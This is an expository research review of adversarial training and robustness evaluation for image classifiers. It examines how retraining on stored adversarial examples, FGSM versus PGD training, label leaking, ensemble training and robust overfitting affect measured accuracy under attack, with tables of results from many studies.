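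They then softened the inherited label by mixing it with the predictions of a network they had already trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the end of training rose from 41.4% to 48.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Most of this gain came from preventing robust overfitting, the loss of accuracy under attack late in training. At the best point during training, the gain was smaller, from 47.4% to 49.1%. Softer labels might also help by discouraging overconfident predictions, so the improvement does not prove that the inherited labels were wrong.

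### Separated classes and the oracle's boundary

If images from different classes lay very close together, no classifier could have high robust accuracy, even when each adversarial example inherits the label of its original image. To check whether they do, Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in another class. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

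| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset the distance is more than twice the limit, so the regions around images of different classes do not overlap. The distances between test images and training images of other classes are slightly larger.

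Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with 100% accuracy on images changed by less than r. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An image that moves by less than r stays less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Training does not necessarily find such a classifier. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached about 93% accuracy under PGD on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. They concluded that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from current training methods and that the data do not make it inevitable.

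They acknowledged that they had measured particular images and not the full distribution, so closer pairs might exist but be too rare to appear in the datasets. Even with complete data, though, one could not tell from the distances how an oracle labels the space between the classes. In the brightness example, the classes are 0.6 apart, and the classifier with its boundary at 0.6 has perfect robust accuracy at a limit of 0.25. The oracle's boundary is at 0.4, but one could not infer this from the dataset. The margin condition of Suggala and colleagues concerns the oracle's boundary, not the gap between samples.

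The real datasets show the same difference. Half the MNIST distance is about 0.37, so by the theorem there is a classifier with perfect robust accuracy on those images at a limit of 0.3. Yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by no more than 0.3 in ways that made people read them as different numbers. On CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 27/255, and the frog that began to look like a deer had changed by at most 16/255.

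Tramèr and colleagues suggested why a network can learn to ignore such changes without losing accuracy on the test set. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an unlimited number of them might include none of the in-between shapes. The images also contain regularities that people do not use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it still does after L∞ changes of 0.4. A network that relies on this number can be accurate, and robust when changed images inherit their original labels, but still predict 8 after the strokes that made the digit an 8 are gone.

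## Retraining studies that test on stored adversarial examples

Accuracy on stored adversarial examples takes little computation to measure, and many retraining studies report no other result on altered images. The experimenter attacks a trained network on both its training images and its test images, adds the altered training images to the training data for retraining, and saves the altered test images for the final evaluation. As in an ordinary held-out test, the retrained network has never trained on the test images in any form. But all the altered images come from attacks on the old network, so a high score means only that the new network doesn't share the old one's mistakes.

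### Four attacks, before and after retraining

The 2020 study by Thakur and colleagues is unusually informative because it reports results for a fresh attack as well as for the test on stored adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, a standard convolutional network called VGG16, had an accuracy of 92.4% on clean images. A second classifier reached 72.4% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

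They used FGSM with an ε of 0.07, about 18/255, and the L2 version of CW, aimed at the class the network considered least likely. They also used DeepFool and Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP). DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes. GAP trains a second network to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

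For each attack, they added 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 originals and retrained. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | Fooling ratio before retraining | Accuracy on stored examples after retraining | Fooling ratio of a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| CW | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

Accuracy on stored examples was similar for all four attacks, but the fooling ratios of fresh attacks varied widely. The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet, where accuracy on stored examples was between 66% and 71%, close to the clean accuracy. Fresh attacks had fooling ratios of 22% for GAP, 48% for FGSM and 99% for both DeepFool and CW.

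The fooling ratio is probably the share of images whose predicted label the attack changes. If it were the share of images labeled wrongly under attack, the 22% for GAP on TinyImageNet would imply 78% accuracy under attack, which is higher than the clean accuracy. The FGSM figure of 44.7% therefore means that accuracy under attack is roughly half, not exactly 55.3%.

Retraining worked best against GAP, perhaps because a network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern. Retraining on only 9,000 altered images still reduced GAP's fooling ratio to 26%. For FGSM, the same reduction in training data lowered accuracy on stored examples from 90.2% to 86.1%, but the fooling ratio of a fresh attack rose only from 44.7% to 47.8%.

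Thakur and colleagues attributed the success of DeepFool and CW to their access to the retrained network's gradients, and FGSM's weaker result to its simplicity. But DeepFool and CW also have no limit on how much they can change an image, so they fool almost any network, even a much more robust one. Retraining might have forced them to make larger changes, which a fooling ratio of 99% wouldn't show, and Thakur and colleagues didn't report the sizes of the changes. FGSM was limited to 0.07, but its single step can miss adversarial examples within that limit, so a stronger attack with the same limit might have fooled the network far more often than 44.7% of the time.

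They also considered a defender who has the altered images but not the originals' labels. They gave each altered image the label of its nearest neighbour among the original images, after compressing CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 numbers to 300. For GAP images, this recovered the inherited label 98% of the time on both datasets. The method relies on the attack changing each image so little that it stays closer to its own original than to any other image. It would work much less well if the defender didn't have the original, because a new photograph's nearest neighbour in pixel space often has a different label.

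### Why stored CW examples are easy to learn

At its standard setting, CW, like DeepFool, moves an image barely across the boundary between two classes. Retraining changes the model's weights, which moves the boundary, and a small shift in the right direction is enough to return the stored image to its original class. The new boundary may still pass close to the original image in another direction, where a new attack on the retrained model can cross it.

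The three-input classifier from the first section, whose weights change from (1, −2, 3) to (1, 1, −5) in retraining, shows how this can happen. A CW attack on the old classifier moves the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.471, 0.257, 0.014), a distance of 0.107. The new classifier gives this stored point a score of 0.66, well inside class A. But it gives the original input a score of only 0.2, which puts that input 0.2/√27, or 0.038, from the new boundary. A new CW attack therefore needs a change only about a third as large as before, even though the retrained classifier passes the stored test.

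A network can also learn to recognise traces that an attack leaves in the images it alters. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports results for five detectors of faked media after training on PGD examples. PGD's success rate fell to 0.3% or less on every detector, but FGSM still succeeded 7% to 43% of the time. FGSM is normally the weaker attack at the same perturbation limit, so general resistance to small changes should have stopped it as well. The paper attributes the difference to detectors learning the artefacts of one attack.

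### The missing control

A retrained network might do well on stored adversarial examples simply because it differs from the network they were generated against. An experimenter could check this by retraining on the original images alone, with the same amount of training, and testing on the same stored examples. If that network scored 85% and the one retrained with adversarial images scored 91%, the adversarial images would account for only six of the 91 points. Thakur and colleagues did not report this control.

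The control could score high on CW examples, since Carlini and Wagner needed larger changes to make their examples fool other networks. It could also score low, since for some pairs of MNIST networks, most of the examples that Szegedy and colleagues made against one also fooled the other. The score probably depends on the attack, its limit and the networks, so each study needs its own control.

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images and then scored them on PGD examples. One group of networks trained on PGD examples, and another on images from a new attack that tries to make a network violate rules such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". A third group trained on images from the reverse attack, which pushes a network towards obeying the rules, to check whether any perturbed images would help.

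The study measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On German traffic signs, the original VGG-16 scored 0.00 on the PGD examples. It scored 0.94 after retraining on PGD examples and 0.91 after retraining on images from the reverse attack. LeNet-5, a smaller network, scored 0.06 originally, 0.91 after retraining on PGD examples and 0.82 after retraining on the reverse-attack images. Most of the gain did not require training on PGD examples. However, all the retrained networks had seen perturbed images, so the experiment doesn't show how a network retrained only on clean images would have scored. The study tested networks on clean images and on examples from one attack after retraining with another, but it did not run a new attack on each retrained network.

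### The same measure in software testing

Software testing researchers often treat altered images as test cases that expose faults, and retraining as the way to fix them. Many of their tools search for images that activate neurons the existing tests don't, much as programmers try to write tests that run every line of a program. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such tools, describes accuracy before and after retraining as the measure of retraining's effect on classifiers.

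In *CAGFuzz*, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) trained a generator to make slightly altered images without attacking any particular network. They added 65% of these images to the training set and mixed the other 35% into the original test set. Before retraining, a VGG-19 network labelled 77.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 75.9% of the mixed set correctly. After retraining, it labelled 96.0% of the mixed set correctly. *CAGFuzz* reports no new attack on the retrained network.

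The size of that gain is a reason for caution. The altered images had lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so learning to handle them can't explain a rise of 20 points. The original VGG-19 was also weak for CIFAR-10, on which the similar network of Thakur and colleagues reached 92%, and further training on clean images might have improved it considerably. Another possible cause is overlap between the training and test data. The tool can keep several altered versions of one photograph, so a 65/35 split of the altered images can put near-copies in both sets unless it keeps them together.

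*Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán and Felderer, 2022) compared ways of choosing which images to retrain on. The test set contained every original test image and an FGSM version of it. In the best results, accuracy on this set rose from 58.9% to 96.7% for German traffic signs and from 47.7% to 71.5% for photographs of landscapes and buildings. Half the images were FGSM examples, so the retrained traffic-sign network must have labelled at least 93.4% of those correctly. The study did not generate new adversarial examples against the retrained networks. The best results came from networks trained from scratch on the original training images plus a few thousand FGSM images. The study did not include a control trained without the FGSM images, which would have needed only one more run.

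Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, did run new attacks on their retrained networks. Their tool, DeepSensor, alters images to activate the neurons that contribute most to changes in the loss. They retrained each network on 500 clean images and 500 altered ones, then attacked it with PGD and three other methods. The attacks' success rates fell by more than 70%.

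These results are hard to accept as evidence of robustness. A fresh attack is informative only if it is strong enough to find the model's failures, and PGD may not have been. Its limit was 0.3 on CIFAR-10, more than nine times the usual 8/255, and 0.5 on ImageNet. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any photograph uniformly grey. Either PGD failed to find adversarial examples that existed, or the limits refer to another scale. The success of DeepFool, one of the other attacks, also fell sharply, although Thakur and colleagues found that it still fooled the model on 99% of images after retraining on a hundred times as many altered images.

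Researchers still test retrained networks on stored adversarial examples. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) used FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, to make adversarial examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They tuned the attacks by hand, and the original networks still labelled between 58% and 75% of the altered images correctly. They then retrained the networks on part of each set of examples and scored them on a held-out tenth of the same set.

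*DILLEMA* (2025) applies a similar test to images from a generative model. Retraining an ImageNet classifier raised its accuracy by 52% on the generated images and by 20% on the original test images. Because the gain on the original images is also large, a control trained for just as long on the original data would be needed to tell how much the generated images contributed.

### Attackers without gradients

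Thakur and colleagues defended retraining despite their CW results. They argued that it is a very strong assumption that attackers will have continuing access to a network's architecture and gradients, and that retraining is an easy defence against those who don't. This is partly reasonable, because testing on stored examples simulates an attacker who made images against the old network and keeps using them after the update. A company that retrains a filter on last month's attacks, for example, has good reason to check that they no longer work.

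But retraining does not reliably stop attackers who lack gradients, because they can still adapt. The only black-box attack in their study was GAP, whose single fixed pattern is easy to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) tested retrained networks against several black-box attacks, including its own, RLAB. Under RLAB, the error rate was 88.6% for a network retrained on examples from SimBA, which tries small changes and keeps those that help, and 97.8% for one retrained on examples from Square, another query-based method. Networks retrained on RLAB examples did better, with error rates of 7.8% under SimBA and 51.6% under Square. RLAB can apply different kinds of distortion, so some of its success may come from changes unlike those in the training data.

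An attacker can also train a substitute network and use its gradients, which is why *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) considers the distinction between full knowledge and black-box access much less important than it seems. If the retraining procedure is public, the attacker can follow it too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes instead of using gradients and keeps the best one each time.

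*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones. This is also a reason to assume an informed attacker even if none exists yet, because testing with full access makes the result depend less on guesses about what attackers will know or try later.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. In a 2023 presentation of the work, they said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's commercial detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Of the rest,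 the ones they examined used tricks that had been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later said that over 9,000 such sites had evaded the detector, which is a stronger claim than saying that the detector was uncertain and passed them to human experts.

Two more cases in the presentation show why gradients may matter little in practice. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker had to get past all of them. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the teams that placed first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and used 320 and 608 queries.

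Later work on network security mostly agrees. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states its conclusion in its title, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see such a system's gradients nor readily query it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. Carlini, co-inventor of the CW attack, similarly said in a 2021 talk that the conditions facing an attacker in malware detection include almost no query access, an unknown model and unknown feature extraction, and that limits based on norms don't matter there.

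This evidence is incomplete because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and it is not always possible to tell from an altered input how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues said at the end of their presentation that they could not yet prove their answer. Most of their cases also involve phishing, spam and similar abuse, so they may not represent attacks on image classifiers whose weights anyone can download.

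The field evidence also does not support retraining on CW examples in particular. If attackers mostly submit pages unlike the training data or use old tricks, training on images with tiny optimised changes prepares a model poorly for them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. To show that retraining is one of those defences, an experimenter would have to let such attackers try again after the retraining, using the methods and access they have in practice.

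## Controlled comparisons that attack the retrained classifier again

In a controlled comparison, researchers train the same kind of network with different attacks, then run several fresh attacks on each finished network. Many comparisons cover FGSM and PGD training, mostly on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Apart from the retraining study by Thakur and colleagues, almost none cover CW training, because CW is too slow to rerun at every training step. The closest evidence comes from training with faster minimum-norm attacks.

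### FGSM training on MNIST

In an early comparison from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a normally trained MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM examples at an L∞ limit of 0.25. A network of the same kind, trained with FGSM examples, mislabelled 17.9% of new FGSM examples generated against it. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was still 81.4%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also includes a control that many retraining studies lack, in which networks were trained on images with random noise instead of FGSM changes. The error rate under FGSM was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel up or down at random by the full limit, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within the limit. Training on altered images therefore gave almost no protection against FGSM unless an attack had chosen the alterations.

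Goodfellow and colleagues then swapped examples between the two networks. FGSM examples made against the normal network fooled the FGSM-trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against the FGSM-trained network itself. This is odd because an attacker with full access to a network can also reuse examples made against another, so full access should never make an attack weaker. A likely explanation is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later cited the result as a hint that adversarially trained networks might remain vulnerable to black-box attacks. The gap was under two percentage points on MNIST but much larger on ImageNet.

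### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large ImageNet network, Inception v3, on one-step attacks. They attacked half the images in each batch and drew a new perturbation limit for each image, up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, because networks trained at a single limit became robust only at that limit. One network trained on FGSM examples. Another trained on a variant that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, and so does not use the correct label. Each network then faced a fresh version of its own training attack:

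| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was up to 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the original image unchanged, so the figure of 88.7% gives no information about robustness.

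Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking and explained it as follows:

1. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of +ε and −ε that it adds to the image depends on that label.
2. The pattern comes from a single simple step, which makes it predictable.
3. During training, the network learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it.
4. In testing, the experimenter again uses the correct label to make the FGSM images and so unintentionally gives the network the answer.

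"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly labels an adversarial example made with the true label but mislabels the corresponding example made without it. The paper also reports 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images for the earlier MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because FGSM caused far more errors on that network than leaking prevented.

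The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or when it took many steps, presumably because its output was then less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing with the usual form of FGSM and suggested replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. It reports higher accuracy on one-step adversarial images than on clean ones even when training made the examples without true labels. Its measurements suggest that after one-step training, a small move in the attack's direction can slightly lower the loss, so the attack helps the network. The two explanations are compatible, because an attack that doesn't use the true label still uses the network's output. That output is usually right, so some information about the label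 may still get into the image.

Avoiding label leaking did not make one-step training robust. At a limit of 16, the network trained on single steps toward the least likely class labelled 73.9% of images correctly under that attack, but only 1.5% under a version with many small steps, compared with 0.7% for a normally trained network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples but gained nothing from it, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

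They still saw some protection against black-box attackers. Among normally trained networks, only 9% to 15% of successful multi-step examples aimed at the least likely class also fooled a second network, compared with 47% to 59% of FGSM examples. An attacker without access to the adversarially trained network would therefore have to rely on one-step examples, which that network seemed to resist.

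### Training on examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. The one-step-trained Inception v3 had an accuracy of 73.4% on one-step examples made against it, but about 64% on examples transferred from other networks, so the black-box attack was stronger.

Their explanation was that one-step training can reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making its loss curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a damaging change. A change to the attack supported the second possibility. They first moved every pixel by half the limit in a random direction, then used the other half for the gradient step. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 35.2% at the same overall limit. An attack with two gradient steps left accuracy at 41.7%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the network's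 gradient.

Examples made against the one-step-trained network were also weak against other networks. They lowered the accuracy of a normally trained Inception v4 to 68.9%, while examples made against a normally trained Inception v3 lowered it to 60.8%. Training had weakened the attack itself, which is different from teaching the network to resist it.

Ensemble adversarial training tries to prevent this by taking some training examples from other networks:

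1. Train several ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Run the one-step attack on the chosen network for half the images in the batch.
4. Train on these examples, with their inherited labels, together with the clean half.

The network being trained can't weaken examples generated from frozen networks. Those networks never change, so their gradients for the whole training set can be computed just once. This makes the method similar to retraining on stored examples, except that the examples come from several networks and alternate with new ones generated against the current network.

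Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with 20 transferred attacks, using networks that had played no part in training. The table converts their error rates to accuracy, at a limit of 16/256:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack on the network itself | Lowest accuracy under a transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, normal | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
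| Inception v3, ensemble | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, normal | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training gained about seven points against transferred attacks and lost a few points against the one-step white-box attack. Its error rates under white-box attacks with a random start or many steps were similar to those of ordinary one-step training. A theorem in the paper bounds the error under a future black-box attack if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

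A 2017 competition tested this claim with attacks from other teams. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on images chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and many later entries built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% under some attacks. A team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network had the best worst-case result, with an accuracy of at least 53.6% under every submitted attack.

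### The CIFAR-10 grid

Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training where Kurakin and colleagues had failed, although on much smaller images. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version at a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
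| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A tester who used only FGSM would have ranked FGSM training 39 points ahead of PGD training. But under PGD, the FGSM-trained network misclassified every image, slightly worse than the network trained without adversarial examples. Its FGSM accuracy also exceeded its clean accuracy, the same warning sign as on ImageNet. The random start that had exposed the ImageNet network made almost no difference here, so passing that check is not enough to show robustness. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM is a more reasonable training attack at smaller perturbation limits, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

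The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 50.0% when the test attack took seven steps to 45.8% when it took 20. Changing the other attack settings did not lower it much further. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, the corresponding network scored 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. With 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, its accuracy fell to 89.3%.

The high MNIST figures may be partly due to the dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixel values below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues argued that rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial training. But when Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into networks by hand, PGD could fool those networks on every test image. Thresholding helps much less with colour photographs.

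The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy under an attack labelled "CW", one percentage point higher than under 20-step PGD. The attack ran PGD for 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss function, so the result shows whether changing the loss helps PGD find more failures, but not how much an image must change before the network mislabels it.

Mądry and colleagues also measured accuracy on examples made from other networks, so stored examples can be compared with a fresh attack. The FGSM-trained network was 56.5% accurate on seven-step PGD examples from a normally trained network, but 0.0% accurate on fresh PGD examples. For the PGD-trained network, the figures were 86.0% and 50.0%. Judged only on the transferred examples, PGD training appears to remove nearly all the damage, since accuracy on clean inputs was 87.3%.

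Accuracy depends heavily on which network the examples come from. PGD examples from a second PGD-trained network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 64.2%, over 20 points lower than examples from a normally trained network did. The FGSM-trained network scored 0.0% on PGD examples from a second FGSM-trained network, so an attacker without access to its weights could have defeated it by training a copy. Margin-loss examples from the second PGD-trained network were much less effective, leaving the first one's accuracy at 78.7%. One possible reason is that the margin loss stops changing an example once the source network misclassifies it, which leaves the example barely across that network's boundary, as with stored CW examples.

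Recent results for plain PGD training are similar. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a widely used small network, with 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10. It scored 85.0% on clean images, 57.0% under FGSM, 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 47.5% under 100-step PGD and 48.2% under the margin-loss version of CW. Accuracy was 46.1% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of these attacks. AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, to 44.3%.

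The choice of attack also affects how large an improvement seems. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales the network's internal signals, which raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. They also tested an earlier module that suppresses some of these signals, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.9 under AutoAttack.

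### Training on minimum-norm examples

PGD training uses the same perturbation limit for every image, whereas the perturbations from a minimum-norm attack vary in size from image to image. These perturbations should be small while the network is easy to fool and grow as the decision boundaries move farther from the images.

Rony and colleagues trained with a fast attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). They capped the size of the perturbation, so it does not keep growing for an image that is already far from any boundary. According to *MMA Training* (2018), the network trains on the clean image if the attack finds no adversarial example.

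*MMA Training* proposes a related method that tries to directly increase the distance from each image to the nearest boundary. It finds the boundary with a version of PGD and has no cap. When the attack fails, the method treats the distance as very large and ignores that example in the update. DDN could replace this version of PGD, since both look for small successful changes.

The published comparisons of DDN make it difficult to isolate the effect of training on minimum-norm examples. Rony and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained against L∞ changes, not L2 changes. *MMA Training* compared its networks with larger DDN networks that Rony and colleagues had already trained. Its comparison with PGD training is closer to a test of the idea, and the paper reports significant improvements under L∞ limits. A cleaner test of DDN would train one architecture with DDN and with PGD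 under the same L2 cap, then report accuracy at several limits and the median distance that the original CW attack needs.

### Robust overfitting

Accuracy under attack also depends on when training stops. In 2020, Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks on test images and then declines, while it continues to rise on training images. When Dong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the decline was six percentage points under AutoAttack.

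Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that clean accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. Error on clean validation images was nearly flat over time, but error on adversarial validation images was not, so they used the adversarial images to decide how long to train.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed a cause. Some features that help to recognise an image belong to several classes. Wheels, for example, suggest both "automobile" and "truck". The argument has four steps:

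1. Early in training, the loss on attacked images is high, and the network lowers it by learning both shared features and features specific to one class.
2. A wheel raises the logit for "truck" even when the image shows an automobile. Since the training label gives "automobile" a probability of 1 and every other class 0, this adds to the loss.
3. Once the loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further on the training images by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to automobiles.
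4. On new images, this makes the network easier to fool, because wheels still helped to rule out birds, cats and the other animals.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's logit on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions by class, compared every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, where an epoch is one pass over the training data, the total rose until accuracy under attack peaked at epoch 108, then fell considerably by the end of training. They found the same difference between the best and final networks with other datasets, architectures and norms. Robustness also declined less at a training limit of 2/255 than at 8/255, which fits their theory that larger limits put more pressure on shared features.

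These measurements show that shared features and robustness rise and fall together, but the loss of shared features could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause. Wei and colleagues also thought that the network memorises individual training images and their altered versions. Their best evidence from an intervention comes from soft labels, in which a second network gives some probability to similar classes. Soft labels preserved the shared features and largely prevented the late decline. But the label-noise explanation of Dong and colleagues also predicts that soft labels will help, so this result fits both explanations.

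### FGSM and PGD training under the same conditions

Many comparisons of training methods use different networks, training schedules or amounts of data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase to remove these differences. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method, used no extra or synthetic images, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Four of the methods show the main pattern:

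| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| LIET, a one-step method | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights during training as the final network. Here, each update combines 99.95% of the old average with 0.05% of the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few epochs. For PGD training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points, nearly as much as the 7.1-point gap between the FGSM row and the plain PGD row.

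We therefore need to know which other rows used averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, together with label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in each training label to the other classes. But they also list PGD training with and without averaging as separate entries, so the plain PGD row appears to be an exception. The PGD figure of 44.3% supports this, because it matches the result of Gonçalves and colleagues, who list no averaging among their training settings. Memory use suggests that FGSM training did use averaging, which requires a second copy of the weights. Peak memory was 1.39 GB for FGSM training and for PGD with averaging, but 1.30 GB for plain PGD, and the same pattern holds on the other two datasets.

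If FGSM training did use averaging, the fair comparison is between 37.3% and 50.5%, a gap of 13 points. The benchmark's finding that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training also depends on whether PGD uses averaging. Many of them beat PGD without averaging, but on CIFAR-10 none beats PGD with averaging under AutoAttack. LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training, comes within 0.5 points of PGD with averaging in a little over a third of the time. It is 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and 0.1 points ahead on TinyImageNet.

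The FGSM figure of 37.3% is far above the 0.0% under PGD that Mądry and colleagues found, probably because of how Pan and Yao chose their checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them under 10-step PGD. During FGSM training, a network can suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to PGD, and this rule selects a checkpoint from before that happens. The low clean accuracy of 69.2% fits this explanation, since an early checkpoint has had less training. The 37.3% therefore measures FGSM training with PGD used to choose the checkpoint, and a developer who kept the last checkpoint instead could get a far less robust network.

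For PGD training, the same rule limits the damage from robust overfitting, but it depends on 10-step PGD finding the network's failures, and sometimes 10-step PGD misses them. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, averaged 50.7% accuracy over three seeds under 10-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures fit two runs with about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and a third with about 3%, although the third run's selected network probably still scored around 47% under 10-step PGD.

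## Why training on FGSM examples can suddenly stop working

During FGSM training, a network can lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It is much more abrupt than robust overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 run at the usual limit of 8/255 in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

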